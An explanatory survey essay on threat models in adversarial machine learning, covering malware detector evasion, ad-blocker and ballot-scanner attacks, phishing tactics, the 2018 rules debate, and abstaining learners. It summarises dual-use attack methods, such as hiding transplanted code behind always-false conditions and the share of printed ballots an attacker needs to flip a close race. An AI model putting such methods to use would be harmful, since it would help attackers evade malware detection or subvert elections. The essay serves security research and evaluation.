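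A detector can therefore be safer than a feature-space test suggests. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that no change to a program can reach certain parts of the feature space. *Phantomware* (2026) defines the set of all working variants of a malware sample, which takes the place of the norm ball, and observes that no attack can succeed if the detector flags every variant in the set.

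Nobody can list all the variants, but a detector can be designed to cover many of them. In a monotonic detector, adding components never lowers the score, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless code. But in an earlier study of Windows malware that Pierazzi and colleagues cite, such detectors had many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average. Attackers might also start with a harmless app and insert a small malicious part.

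Feature-space tests can also make a detector look safer than it is. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors by transplanting pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They put each piece behind a condition that is always false but hard for program-analysis tools to resolve. The added code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but the detector still counts that code's components.

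They used about 170,000 apps and attacked the malware in the test set that each detector had caught, which came to 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. The attack succeeded on every app that their transplantation software could process without an error. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, as its designers intended. But one transplant can change many features, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar in size and other statistics to those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by an Lp norm "overestimates" the defence's robustness. Lowd and Meek's attacker cost function avoids this mistake in principle.

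These attackers also accepted more constraints than a malware author faces. They started from a given sample, kept its behaviour and made the result look plausible. A malware author who can write a new program from scratch has every option these attackers had, and more.

### Ad-blocking: a case for small changes

Most ad-blockers recognise advertisements by their web addresses and page code, which publishers keep changing to avoid detection. A perceptual ad-blocker instead uses what appears on the screen. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) calls this "a perfect example" of a system for which the usual threat model is appropriate, and presents it as a reply to Gilmer and colleagues.

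Their argument rests on the attacker's situation. An advertising network has a particular advertisement to show on a particular page, and cannot keep trying different ones until one gets past the ad-blocker. The ad-blocker runs in the user's browser, so anyone can download it and study its classifier. The user should notice nothing, because publishers don't want to spoil their pages. Rules against deceptive advertising also stop them from removing the logo that identifies an advertisement.

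They tested seven visual classifiers. L∞ changes of 2/255 to 4/255 evaded all three that examine individual frames on a page, with a 100% success rate. L2 changes of at most 2 did the same for two that look for the logo or its text. A publisher could evade a network that examines a screenshot of the whole page by using the same 99% transparent mask on different websites. The test sets were small, with at most 41 logos or 39 framed advertisements, but success rates this high leave little doubt that the classifiers were vulnerable.

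The remaining classifier uses average hashing, which shrinks an image and records which pixels are brighter than the average. Changes that are small in an Lp norm have almost no effect on it. Adding up to three empty rows or columns to the logo fooled it every time, although users would hardly notice them. The classifier would therefore pass a robustness test limited to small Lp changes, even though anybody can evade it by slightly widening the logo's margin.

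Tramèr and colleagues describe a small norm as a sufficient condition for imperceptibility. This is enough for an attacker, who needs only one invisible change that works. A defender has to consider every invisible change, including those with a large norm. A successful norm-bounded attack therefore shows that an ad-blocker is insecure, but an ad-blocker that resists such attacks may still be insecure.

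The fit is also looser than "perfect" suggests. Users never see the unaltered advertisement, so they cannot compare it with the altered one, and a slightly different texture or border would work just as well for the ad network. The advertisement only has to keep its message and not annoy anyone, which is closer to a content-preserving and non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable one.

Other attackers in the same study have no assigned starting point. A publisher who wants to detect ad-blockers can add faint rectangles to the page background, and the classifier mistakes them for advertisements. In another attack, a Facebook user uploads an image that makes the ad-blocker hide somebody else's post. The user can choose any such image that looks normal.

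### Election ballots: noise that a voter must not see

Printed ballots are a closer match. Most American voters mark a paper ballot by filling in a small oval, called a bubble, next to a candidate's name, and a scanner decides which bubbles are filled. Researchers have proposed neural networks for this task. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who compromises a ballot printer and adds faint noise to one candidate's empty bubble so that the scanner reads it as filled.

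Several features of the standard threat model have real counterparts in an attack on ballots. The attacker must start from the official ballot design and add noise that voters won't notice. White-box knowledge is realistic because federal guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. The attacker can also reuse the same noise on every ballot, because the empty bubbles are supposed to be identical. The threat is still hypothetical, since the researchers attacked common image models and not the software of any actual voting machine.

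Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, calculated how many ballots such an attacker would need to compromise. Suppose the leading candidate has 48% of the vote, the attacker's candidate has 46%, and 6% of voters leave this contest blank. On a compromised ballot, a blank becomes a vote for the attacker's candidate. A vote for the leader becomes invalid because the machine detects two marks, which is the worst case for the election. Each compromised ballot moves the margin by 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54 votes on average, so adding noise to 0.02/0.54, or 3.7%, of the ballots is enough to cancel the lead.

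With 100,000 ballots, the formula gives the attacker a 95% chance of winning if about 4.6% carry the noise. These figures assume that the noise always works, and they depend heavily on the rule for double marks. If officials examined double-marked ballots by hand and counted them for the leader, only the blanks would help the attacker, who would need to compromise a third of all ballots just to cancel the lead.

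Kamal and colleagues then tested whether the noise survives printing. They attacked four models with six kinds of norm-bounded attack at six budgets each, and printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled. The table gives the models' accuracy on the digital images and then on the printed ones, for three of the attacks:

| Model | L∞, 16/255 | L1, 20 | L2, 2 |
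|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 50% → 58% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 55% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50% → 71% | 0% → 95% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 99% |
| CaiT | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

The L∞ attack fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on every digital image but was useless against both once the images were printed. The L1 attack, which measures the noise by adding up the sizes of all changes, was the most effective against three of the four models on printed images, but not on digital ones. An attacker who chose the type of noise by its digital results could easily pick one that works less well in print.

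The accuracies of 50% often mean that a model classified every blank bubble as filled while still classifying the filled ones correctly. This is complete success for an attacker who only adds votes to blank bubbles. Robust accuracy averages over both kinds of mistake, so it can understate how often the model makes the one this attacker needs.

To set the budgets, Kamal and colleagues asked six election security experts to look at printed examples and choose the largest amount of noise they considered unnoticeable. The budget for each attack was the most common answer across all four models, which hides large differences between the models. For CaiT, all six experts put the L1 limit at 4 or less and the L∞ limit at 8/255 or less, but the main results use 20 and 16/255. Noise with the same L1 budget can therefore be more visible for one model than for another, even when every attack starts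 from nearly the same picture of an empty oval.

The experts' own limits change the result for CaiT considerably. Its accuracy on printed bubbles is 97.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 74.6% at an L1 budget of 4. If all the errors are on blank bubbles, the model misreads about 6% of them in the L∞ test and 51% in the L1 test. The threat remains, since Mahmood and colleagues found that a 5% success rate could change the outcome of certain close contests. They also note that auditing the paper ballots can reveal a wrong outcome, though not necessarily its cause.

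The L1 and L2 limits also exclude changes that a compromised printer could easily make. A bubble image has 2,000 pixels. Darkening all of them by 5% is within the L∞ limit of 16/255, but the L2 distance is 2.24, just over the limit of 2, and the L1 distance is 100, five times the limit. A voter might mistake the tint for the colour of the paper. Norm bounds suit this attacker better than any other in this section, but they require people to choose limits for each model, test on printed paper and count each kind of error separately.

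### What a program can check

Checking a norm bound takes one subtraction and a little arithmetic per input. Four of the five action spaces have no test this simple. The unconstrained space requires no check on the input itself, but an arbitrary picture still needs a labelling oracle, although the right answer is obvious for a stolen phone.

Software payloads are the most promising case for automatic checks, since an evaluator can run the altered program. But no program can decide in general whether two others behave the same way, so evaluators have to rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on a simulated phone but could not explore every path through the code. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, compared what the malware did before and after the changes and found that it kept its function in 89% of cases. *DroidBreaker*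 (2026) describes the problem of keeping altered Android malware functional as "far from being solved", partly because earlier tests were incomplete. An evaluator who counts broken malware as a successful attack will overstate the danger.

No known function can determine whether an altered picture preserves its content. Learned distances such as LPIPS are no substitute, because attackers can fool them too. A workaround is to allow only changes that preserve content by construction. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Their program kept every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit unchanged and altered the background freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digits also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network. Such tests are easy to run and can expose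 a weak defence, but passing them shows only that a defence withstands the kinds of change the testers thought to include.

Whether an input is indistinguishable or non-suspicious depends on human judgment. In the game from *SoK*, each of the five situations needs its own distinguisher. For non-suspicious inputs, evaluators must also reproduce the setting, because a guard at an entrance pays closer attention than someone half listening to the television.

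These checks make evaluation slow. Pierazzi and colleagues needed about a month to run all their configurations, so they used only one train-test split. The ballot study required a panel of experts and at least 1,500 printed sheets, with 96 bubbles per page. The experts disagreed with one another. For L2 noise aimed at the linear model, their limits ranged from 1 to 5. The printed attack never fooled that model at a limit of 1, but it reduced the model's accuracy to 47% at a limit of 5.

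## The 2018 argument that the rules should follow actual threats

Gilmer and colleagues devised the five action spaces as part of an argument. In July 2018 they set out to show that most research on defences against small perturbations has little to do with security, although many of its papers give security as their motive. One of the five authors was Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fixed budget in 2014 and who disagreed with the others on one point. They did not object to studying small perturbations in order to understand neural networks, and they exempted some older research on spam, malware and intrusion detection. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

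1. A paper that claims to improve security must describe an attacker who could plausibly exist, and at least one real system worth attacking.
2. The usual rules, under which chance picks the image and the attacker changes it by at most ε, come closest to the action space of indistinguishable perturbations.
3. No known system forces an attacker to stay indistinguishable.
4. The stories that papers tell to justify the rules describe attackers who have easier options.
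5. Robustness under these rules therefore has no clear relationship to security.

### An attacker who could exist

Cryptographers do not follow the first premise literally, since the adversary in IND-CPA can do more than a real eavesdropper. The norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic because it can do less than a real attacker. A weaker version of the premise is safer and is enough for the rest of the argument. It requires the attacker in the rules to be able to do at least what a plausible attacker can do.

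For the second premise, Gilmer and colleagues had to infer the usual rules from how papers ran their tests, because many papers never stated them. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview from the previous month, gives a different reason for these rules. He says the small norm ball is meant to let researchers reuse the original image's label, and whether people notice the change is secondary. This is a fair objection to the premise, but it doesn't support the claim about security. Goodfellow also calls norm balls a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and "not a current, applied security problem".

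The third premise depends on the difference between a requirement and a preference. Gilmer and colleagues agree that an attacker often benefits from a less visible change, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot succeed invisibly can still try a more visible change or a different starting point. A defence that stops only invisible attacks therefore makes the attacker's task harder, perhaps only slightly.

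Perceptual ad-blockers and printed ballots are the best counterexamples so far. Gilmer and colleagues allowed for such cases, writing that if a realistic example emerged, researchers should study that particular system. The ballot studies did this, but they don't justify using the same rules for every image classifier.

### Stop signs, cheques and licence plates

In the most common story, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could instead put stickers on the sign, cover it with a bag or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every possible classifier. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. Its designers might not want a classifier that resists tiny changes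 but misreads more unaltered signs.

This reply overlooks that people notice a fallen sign and put it back, and that a fallen sign endangers human drivers too. Someone who wants to harm only self-driving cars, over many weeks, therefore has a reason to be subtle. Even so, the altered sign only has to look ordinary to passing drivers, who never see it next to the original, so it could have visible scratches or a faded patch.

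In another example, a driver alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver might want the plate to look normal in case the police stop the car for some other reason. But people can review the photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can challenge the ticket, so Gilmer and colleagues think the driver would prefer a method that also defeats human reviewers, such as a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud.

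The cheque story has the same weakness. A criminal alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than a person would. A bank teller who compares the cheque with the recorded amount sees the mismatch at once, and the bank reverses the payment. An ordinary forgery fools both the machine and the teller. In both stories, an error that only the machine makes leaves evidence that anyone can check.

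Gilmer and colleagues also rejected the malware and face recognition stories, because those attackers have much more freedom than the usual rules allow. They knew of no applied work that used the usual rules to secure a real system. Refuting the existing stories doesn't rule out a better one, but under the first premise, whoever proposes a defence has to supply it.

### A defence outside its own rules

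To show the effect of ignoring the distance limit, the 2018 paper used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken that network under its own rules, which set an L∞ limit of 0.3. The paper modelled its attacker on a harasser who must keep a victim recognisable, so it required only that people could still read the original digit.

As the previous section described, changing only the background reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, and random lines fooled it after a median of six queries. The background changes were large in every Lp norm. A norm ball big enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits, so improving norm-bounded robustness is unlikely to stop this attack. The lines are more worrying in practice because anybody can draw them.

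Gilmer and colleagues call the first result unsurprising, since the network's designers never claimed it would resist such changes. They give no figures for an undefended network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the defence helped or did harm. It may have done harm, since the same kind of training made an MNIST network more vulnerable to small shifts and rotations.

### Submitting unmodified inputs

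In the simplest attack in the paper, the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Every classifier with some test error is vulnerable, and a defence that raises test error makes the attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences raised test error.

The CIFAR-10 accuracies reported earlier show the size of the effect. The table is for an attacker who draws images at random, and it treats the 98 robust models as one model with their average accuracy.

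| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Average number of images until an error | Chance of an error within ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.5% | 200 | 5% |
| Leading robust network | 93.68% | 16 | 48% |
| Average of 98 robust models | 87.49% | 8 | 74% |

People carry out this attack for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that checks whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Its users, who presumably had no expertise in machine learning, posted pictures on Twitter of things that fooled it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced some of these pictures, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

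"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" concludes that one should assume a system becomes less secure when its test error rises. This is too general, because test error counts every kind of mistake, while someone uploading banned pictures benefits only when the filter lets one through. A defence could mislabel more harmless pictures and still catch more banned ones. To exploit the filter's errors, the attacker also needs a supply of pictures and the ability to keep trying. An attacker who wants to upload one particular picture gains nothing from errors on other pictures if the filter recognises that one.

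### Goodfellow's dissent and the 7.1% figure

The other authors also suggested that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of the permitted inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, in a subsection devoted to his view. He argued that attackers care about whether errors are easy to find, whether they recur, and whether the same input fools many models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original. Together these images have zero volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them, and an attacker knows exactly how to find them. Classifier A from two sections earlier, which fails on a millionth of the ball around each image, has the same problem.

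He is right that volume predicts success only for attackers who choose inputs at random. But his objection doesn't rule out the test-set attack, because an attacker who can try many inputs doesn't need to know where the errors are.

Goodfellow's alternative is to estimate how often attackers will be present. Assuming that they never are is usually too optimistic, and assuming that they always are is too pessimistic. If a defence loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones, it makes fewer errors overall once the attacked share of inputs exceeds

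$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

His example was a defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, trains a network to give an image and its attacked version similar logits, which are the scores it computes before converting them to probabilities. Against targeted L∞ attacks of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues measured 27.9% accuracy with ALP and 0.7% with regular training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 72%.

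A plot in the 2018 argument shows ALP overtaking the undefended network once attackers alter more than 7.1% of images. If the plot uses these figures, the undefended network must have had about 74.1% accuracy on ordinary images. When 71 of every 1,000 images are altered, ALP gets about 19 more of those right than the undefended network does, and about 19 fewer of the other 929. A third network, with plain adversarial training, is never the best of the three, even though it is more accurate than ALP on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended network.

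Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) challenged that figure the same month in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked a published ALP network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten, and its accuracy dropped to 0.6%. The network gained almost no accuracy under attack and lost some on ordinary images, so it would not be worth using however common attackers were. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their own figures came from different models, which they had not released.

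The method of calculation is still valid even though the example failed. For CIFAR-10, if we assume that attacks fool the best ordinary classifier on every image, the leading robust network breaks even with it when attackers alter 7.3% of the images. A network with the average scores of the 98 robust models breaks even at about 18%. These shares are probably too low, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound and so overstates *b*.

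The calculation also depends on what the attackers do, because it counts only those who stay within the budget. A high rate of attacks by people who crop their pictures therefore does not justify the defence. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although losing an important email is worse than receiving one more spam message.

### Is robustness to small changes necessary?

Defenders of the usual rules, including Carlini et al. and Croce et al., mostly reply that norm-bounded robustness is necessary but not sufficient for security. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes it as the bedrock for other kinds of robustness, and adds that a better rule would need a notion of similarity in meaning, which nobody can formalise.

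Robustness to small changes is "necessary" against an attacker who can set every pixel exactly and who knows the model or can imitate it. This attacker can always use a small change that preserves the label, even if other attacks are also allowed, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against an attacker with more options.

Other attackers lack that option. Noise added by someone printing ballots may not survive the printing, and a malware author cannot adjust a detector's features one at a time. Robustness is also unnecessary where the allowed change is large enough to alter what a picture shows.

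Securing a system may also require different measures from securing a classifier. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that developers can manage the risk by means other than robust models. Gilmer and colleagues had already given examples, such as a voice assistant that tells its owner whenever it receives a command. Even *Is Certifying* leaves open whether a robust model makes the larger system safe, and calls the question relatively unexplored.

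If an attacker can freely choose the picture, security requires robustness on practically every picture. A network with 73.71% robust accuracy doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker can pick from the other 26%. Moving from 46% to 74% may be progress towards the condition, but it improves security only against people who have few pictures to choose from. If the same training makes the network worse against shifts or on unaltered images, the system may become less secure.

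A stronger reply is that a toy problem can be informative. If nobody can protect a classifier against an attacker this limited, there is no reason to trust one against an attacker with more freedom. Goodfellow compares norm balls to the fruit flies that biologists study. Gilmer and colleagues write that the inventors of the rules hoped a solution would carry over to other problems, but that the best solutions optimised the metric directly and did not carry over.

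Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different toy problem, testing classifiers on families of random transformations that developers had not used in training. This test is easier to run than a search for the worst case. Researchers relying on such searches had already overestimated 18 defences. A classifier can withstand random changes and still fail against deliberate ones, but the test is useful as a first check, since a filter that random lines can defeat is not ready for a more capable attacker.

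There is little to dispute about studying small perturbations for purposes other than security. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning in general. A paper presented this way does not need a realistic attacker.

### What attackers do

The 2018 argument relied mostly on hypothetical attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for records of real ones in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no incident that they could trace to gradient-based adversarial examples.

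They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos and login forms, and sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, these included 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples in the narrow sense. The rest simply differed from the training data, for example because they showed a new logo.

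These were the most common tactics among the 100 pages, some of which used several:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. These tricks fit the 2018 description well. The attacker designs a page from scratch, the victim it must convince cannot compare it with an original, and the number of pixels that differ does not matter.

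However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A strong attack aims for a confident wrong answer, and a page that the detector confidently judged harmless would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also could not prove how an attacker had made a page. Apruzzese and colleagues titled their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", but in a later presentation they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

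Later studies support the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures. Removing the logo is enough to defeat detectors that rely on it, because they can no longer match the page to the company it imitates and check whether the web address belongs to that company. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and his co-authors for this, so it is not an independent count. It also gives reasons to expect no such attacks, since outsiders usually cannot see the model's gradients and such systems don't answer their queries.

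*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* reviews supposedly real attacks on AI systems, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. In some cases, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

### The whole system and the attacker's costs

Real systems also have other defences in front of the classifier. Apruzzese and his co-authors, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers that Facebook used against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of model researchers usually attack. A blocked user cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same upload may get a different response next time. These layers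 hinder attacks that need thousands of queries, and hinder the test-set attack for the same reason.

Counting queries is a poor way to measure an attacker's effort, though. In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Place | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1st | 320 |
| 2nd | 343 |
| 3rd | 608 |
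| 4th | 9,982 |

The winners were two specialists who finished on the last of the 42 days. The person in third place worked alone and finished on day 12. The third-place attack took much less working time than the winning one but used almost twice as many queries.

Apruzzese and his co-authors infer that attackers will prefer simple tricks to methods that need a lot of computation. But they also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature takes more effort than the optimisation. If software makes such tools easy to build, attackers' habits in 2022 become a weaker guide to their future behaviour.

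Attackers may also be able to run the same kind of search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that follows the gradient to find promising changes, tries many of them and keeps the best. An attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best, though this takes more attempts. The absence of gradient-based attacks in the wild is therefore good evidence about how attackers work today, but weaker evidence about which errors they could find.

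### How far practice changed

Apruzzese and his co-authors also found 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, the three years after the 2018 argument. Of these papers, 63% used image data, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A fifth ran experiments on real systems, and three papers gave a cost in money. More of the attack papers had begun to limit what the attacker knows or how many queries they may make.

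Advice about testing seems to have spread further than advice about threats. Gilmer and colleagues warned against evaluations in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, a sign that the attack is failing for the wrong reason. Evaluators now routinely ask for adaptive attacks, and the ImageNet-UA benchmark resembles the test that the 2018 paper proposed. Work on malware and ballots has replaced or supplemented the perturbation norm with checks on working programs and printed paper.

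The old rules remain common for general image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 adversarially trained models using a fixed budget of 16, and finds that attacks designed on such models fool other models more often than those designed on ordinary models. Shirian and colleagues were still studying the L1 norm in October 2026. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that the field lacks a systematic framework for deciding whether an attack is realistic, seven years after Gilmer and colleagues proposed their categories.

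The reasons for this persistence are mostly practical. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, lists three attractions of the norm-bounded threat model: it applies to many kinds of system, attacks are easy to construct, and it matches an intuitive idea of what people and machines can perceive. Researchers can also use it without contacting the owner of a system that someone wants to attack.

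## Attackers who may submit any input: a contest and a theorem

Two months after the 2018 argument, Goodfellow and several other researchers tried to replace the usual rules. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any picture, as long as people agree on what it shows.

### Bird or bicycle

The classifier must tell birds from bicycles but may abstain. A single confident error, such as calling a bird a bicycle, breaks the defence. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can label such pictures reliably and ordinary networks already make no errors on unaltered ones, yet hand-written rules would probably not solve it.

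At least three people, called taskers, check each submitted picture. They say whether it contains a bird anywhere, including a toy or a cartoon, and then answer the same question about a bicycle. They can answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two unsure options, and should give a definite answer only if they are confident that no other tasker will give the opposite one. The picture counts only if every tasker answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The largest bird or bicycle must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. Photorealistic renderings are allowed, so an attacker can use an image generator.

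A classifier that always abstained would never make an error. To enter, a defence must therefore label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without making any errors. It may abstain on the rest and on anything an attacker submits.

Attackers receive the defence's code and parameters, and each team may submit up to ten pictures a day. The organisers publish the submissions every week, and new defences must withstand all earlier submissions. Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days while a reward was offered for breaking it, and the other half to successful attackers. Defenders who consider a picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

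### A warm-up without a main stage

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, to test their software and check that the task was solvable. They warned that a defence could pass the warm-up without being robust, and built an example that adds random noise to the picture and rounds the network's outputs to 0 or 1. This stops both of the warm-up's pixel attacks by hiding which changes help.

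These are three of the entries in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The figures show each model's accuracy when it abstains on 20% of the pictures.

| Entry | Date | Shifts and rotations | L∞ changes | L2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

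After the last of these entries, the organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the main stage. That notice is still in the repository. Nobody has changed the repository since 17 September 2020, according to a listing of the project, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The main stage apparently never opened, so nobody could win the prize, and the organisers gave no reason for the delay in their notice. The perfect warm-up score doesn't show how the winning entry would have done against attackers who could study it.

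### The contest as a security definition

The contest's winning condition is much closer to what a real attacker wants than the norm-bounded one is. The attacker has no starting point or distance limit, and succeeds only if the answer is wrong for the submitted picture itself, as under the error-region definition. Villa and colleagues' game for AI systems relied on a test for wrong outputs that nobody can implement, whereas the contest uses taskers to judge whether an answer is wrong.

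They can do this job only because the rules exclude doubtful pictures, such as a heron half hidden by reeds or a painting of a bicycle. A defence could therefore win the contest and still fail on every picture the rules exclude. A filter for banned pictures would have to handle the equivalents of both examples, and few filters deal with two classes that people never confuse.

Human judges also make the test slow and open to manipulation. Attackers can run the model themselves and submit only pictures that fool it, and they can also look for pictures that mislead the judges. That second risk is one reason to have an appeals process, although appeals take time too.

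The contest's result is pass or fail, which gives researchers little to compare. A defence that makes its only error on day 89 loses just as one that fails within an hour does. The organisers considered smaller prizes for defences that survived for less time. Surviving all 90 days means only that the contestants found no error.

Because the contest does not penalize abstention, a classifier that abstained on every altered picture could win, even though its robust accuracy would be 0% if abstentions counted as failures. Abstaining this often may be acceptable for a filter that sends doubtful pictures to human moderators. But an attacker could flood the moderators with such pictures. Barreno and colleagues would call this an availability attack, and the contest would not count it.

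Brown and colleagues also calculated how few images a norm-bounded test covers. By their formula, L∞ changes of up to 16/255 to 40,152 ImageNet test images can produce about one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images (they print one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, apparently by mistake). This fraction overstates the gap between such a test and the contest, because nearly all the other possible images look like noise and would be invalid in the contest too.

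### A guarantee against arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a learner can limit its errors even when an attacker chooses the test inputs freely. Their motivating examples include explicit-image filters, which spammers evade with conspicuous changes such as a large coloured rectangle.

No classifier that must always answer can have such a guarantee, because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it over and over. Letting the classifier abstain isn't enough if it judges each input separately, since the attacker can look for a misclassified input on which it doesn't abstain. The learner in *Beyond Perturbations* therefore sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it decides where to abstain.

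Suppose the inputs are numbers, the true label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 elsewhere, and every training example has the label 0. The interval must then lie in a gap between training examples or beyond the outermost ones. If 500 test inputs fall in one gap, they might all have the label 1, so the learner abstains there. It answers 0 in any gap with at most, say, 20 test inputs. Since the interval fits into only one gap, the learner makes at most 20 errors.

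Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other problems:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with h on more than a small share τ of the test inputs, counting only those on which the learner still answers.

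The true labelling is one of the possible rivals, so if h were still wrong on more than a fraction τ of the test inputs, the true labelling would disagree with h on that many inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs of the same kind.

The guarantee covers two rates. The error rate is the share of the n test inputs that the learner answers wrongly. The rejection rate is the share of n ordinary inputs on which it would abstain, measured on the test set as it was before the attacker changed it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not limit abstentions on the attacker's inputs, because abstaining on all of them may be the right response. With probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most

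$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here n is also the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the permitted classifiers are. It is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

### What the guarantee costs

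For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, τ is 7.6%. If an attacker replaces 3,000 of the test inputs, the learner makes at most about 760 errors and abstains on at most about 760 of the 7,000 unchanged inputs. It may abstain on all 3,000 of the attacker's inputs. These bounds hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the classifier, the algorithm and the training data.

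Unlike the contest, the guarantee allows some errors, so it would not satisfy someone who has to stop every banned picture. The attacker may still get hundreds through. With a million examples of each kind, τ falls to 0.9%, but that still allows about 9,000 errors.

The bound also needs far more data for images. A linear classifier for pictures with 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, has a VC dimension of 3,073. Getting τ down to 10% would take about 15 million labelled pictures and as many test pictures. In ordinary learning, the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, but here it shrinks only with the square root of d/n, so a bound ten times lower takes about a hundred times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some problems no learner can improve on this square-root rate.

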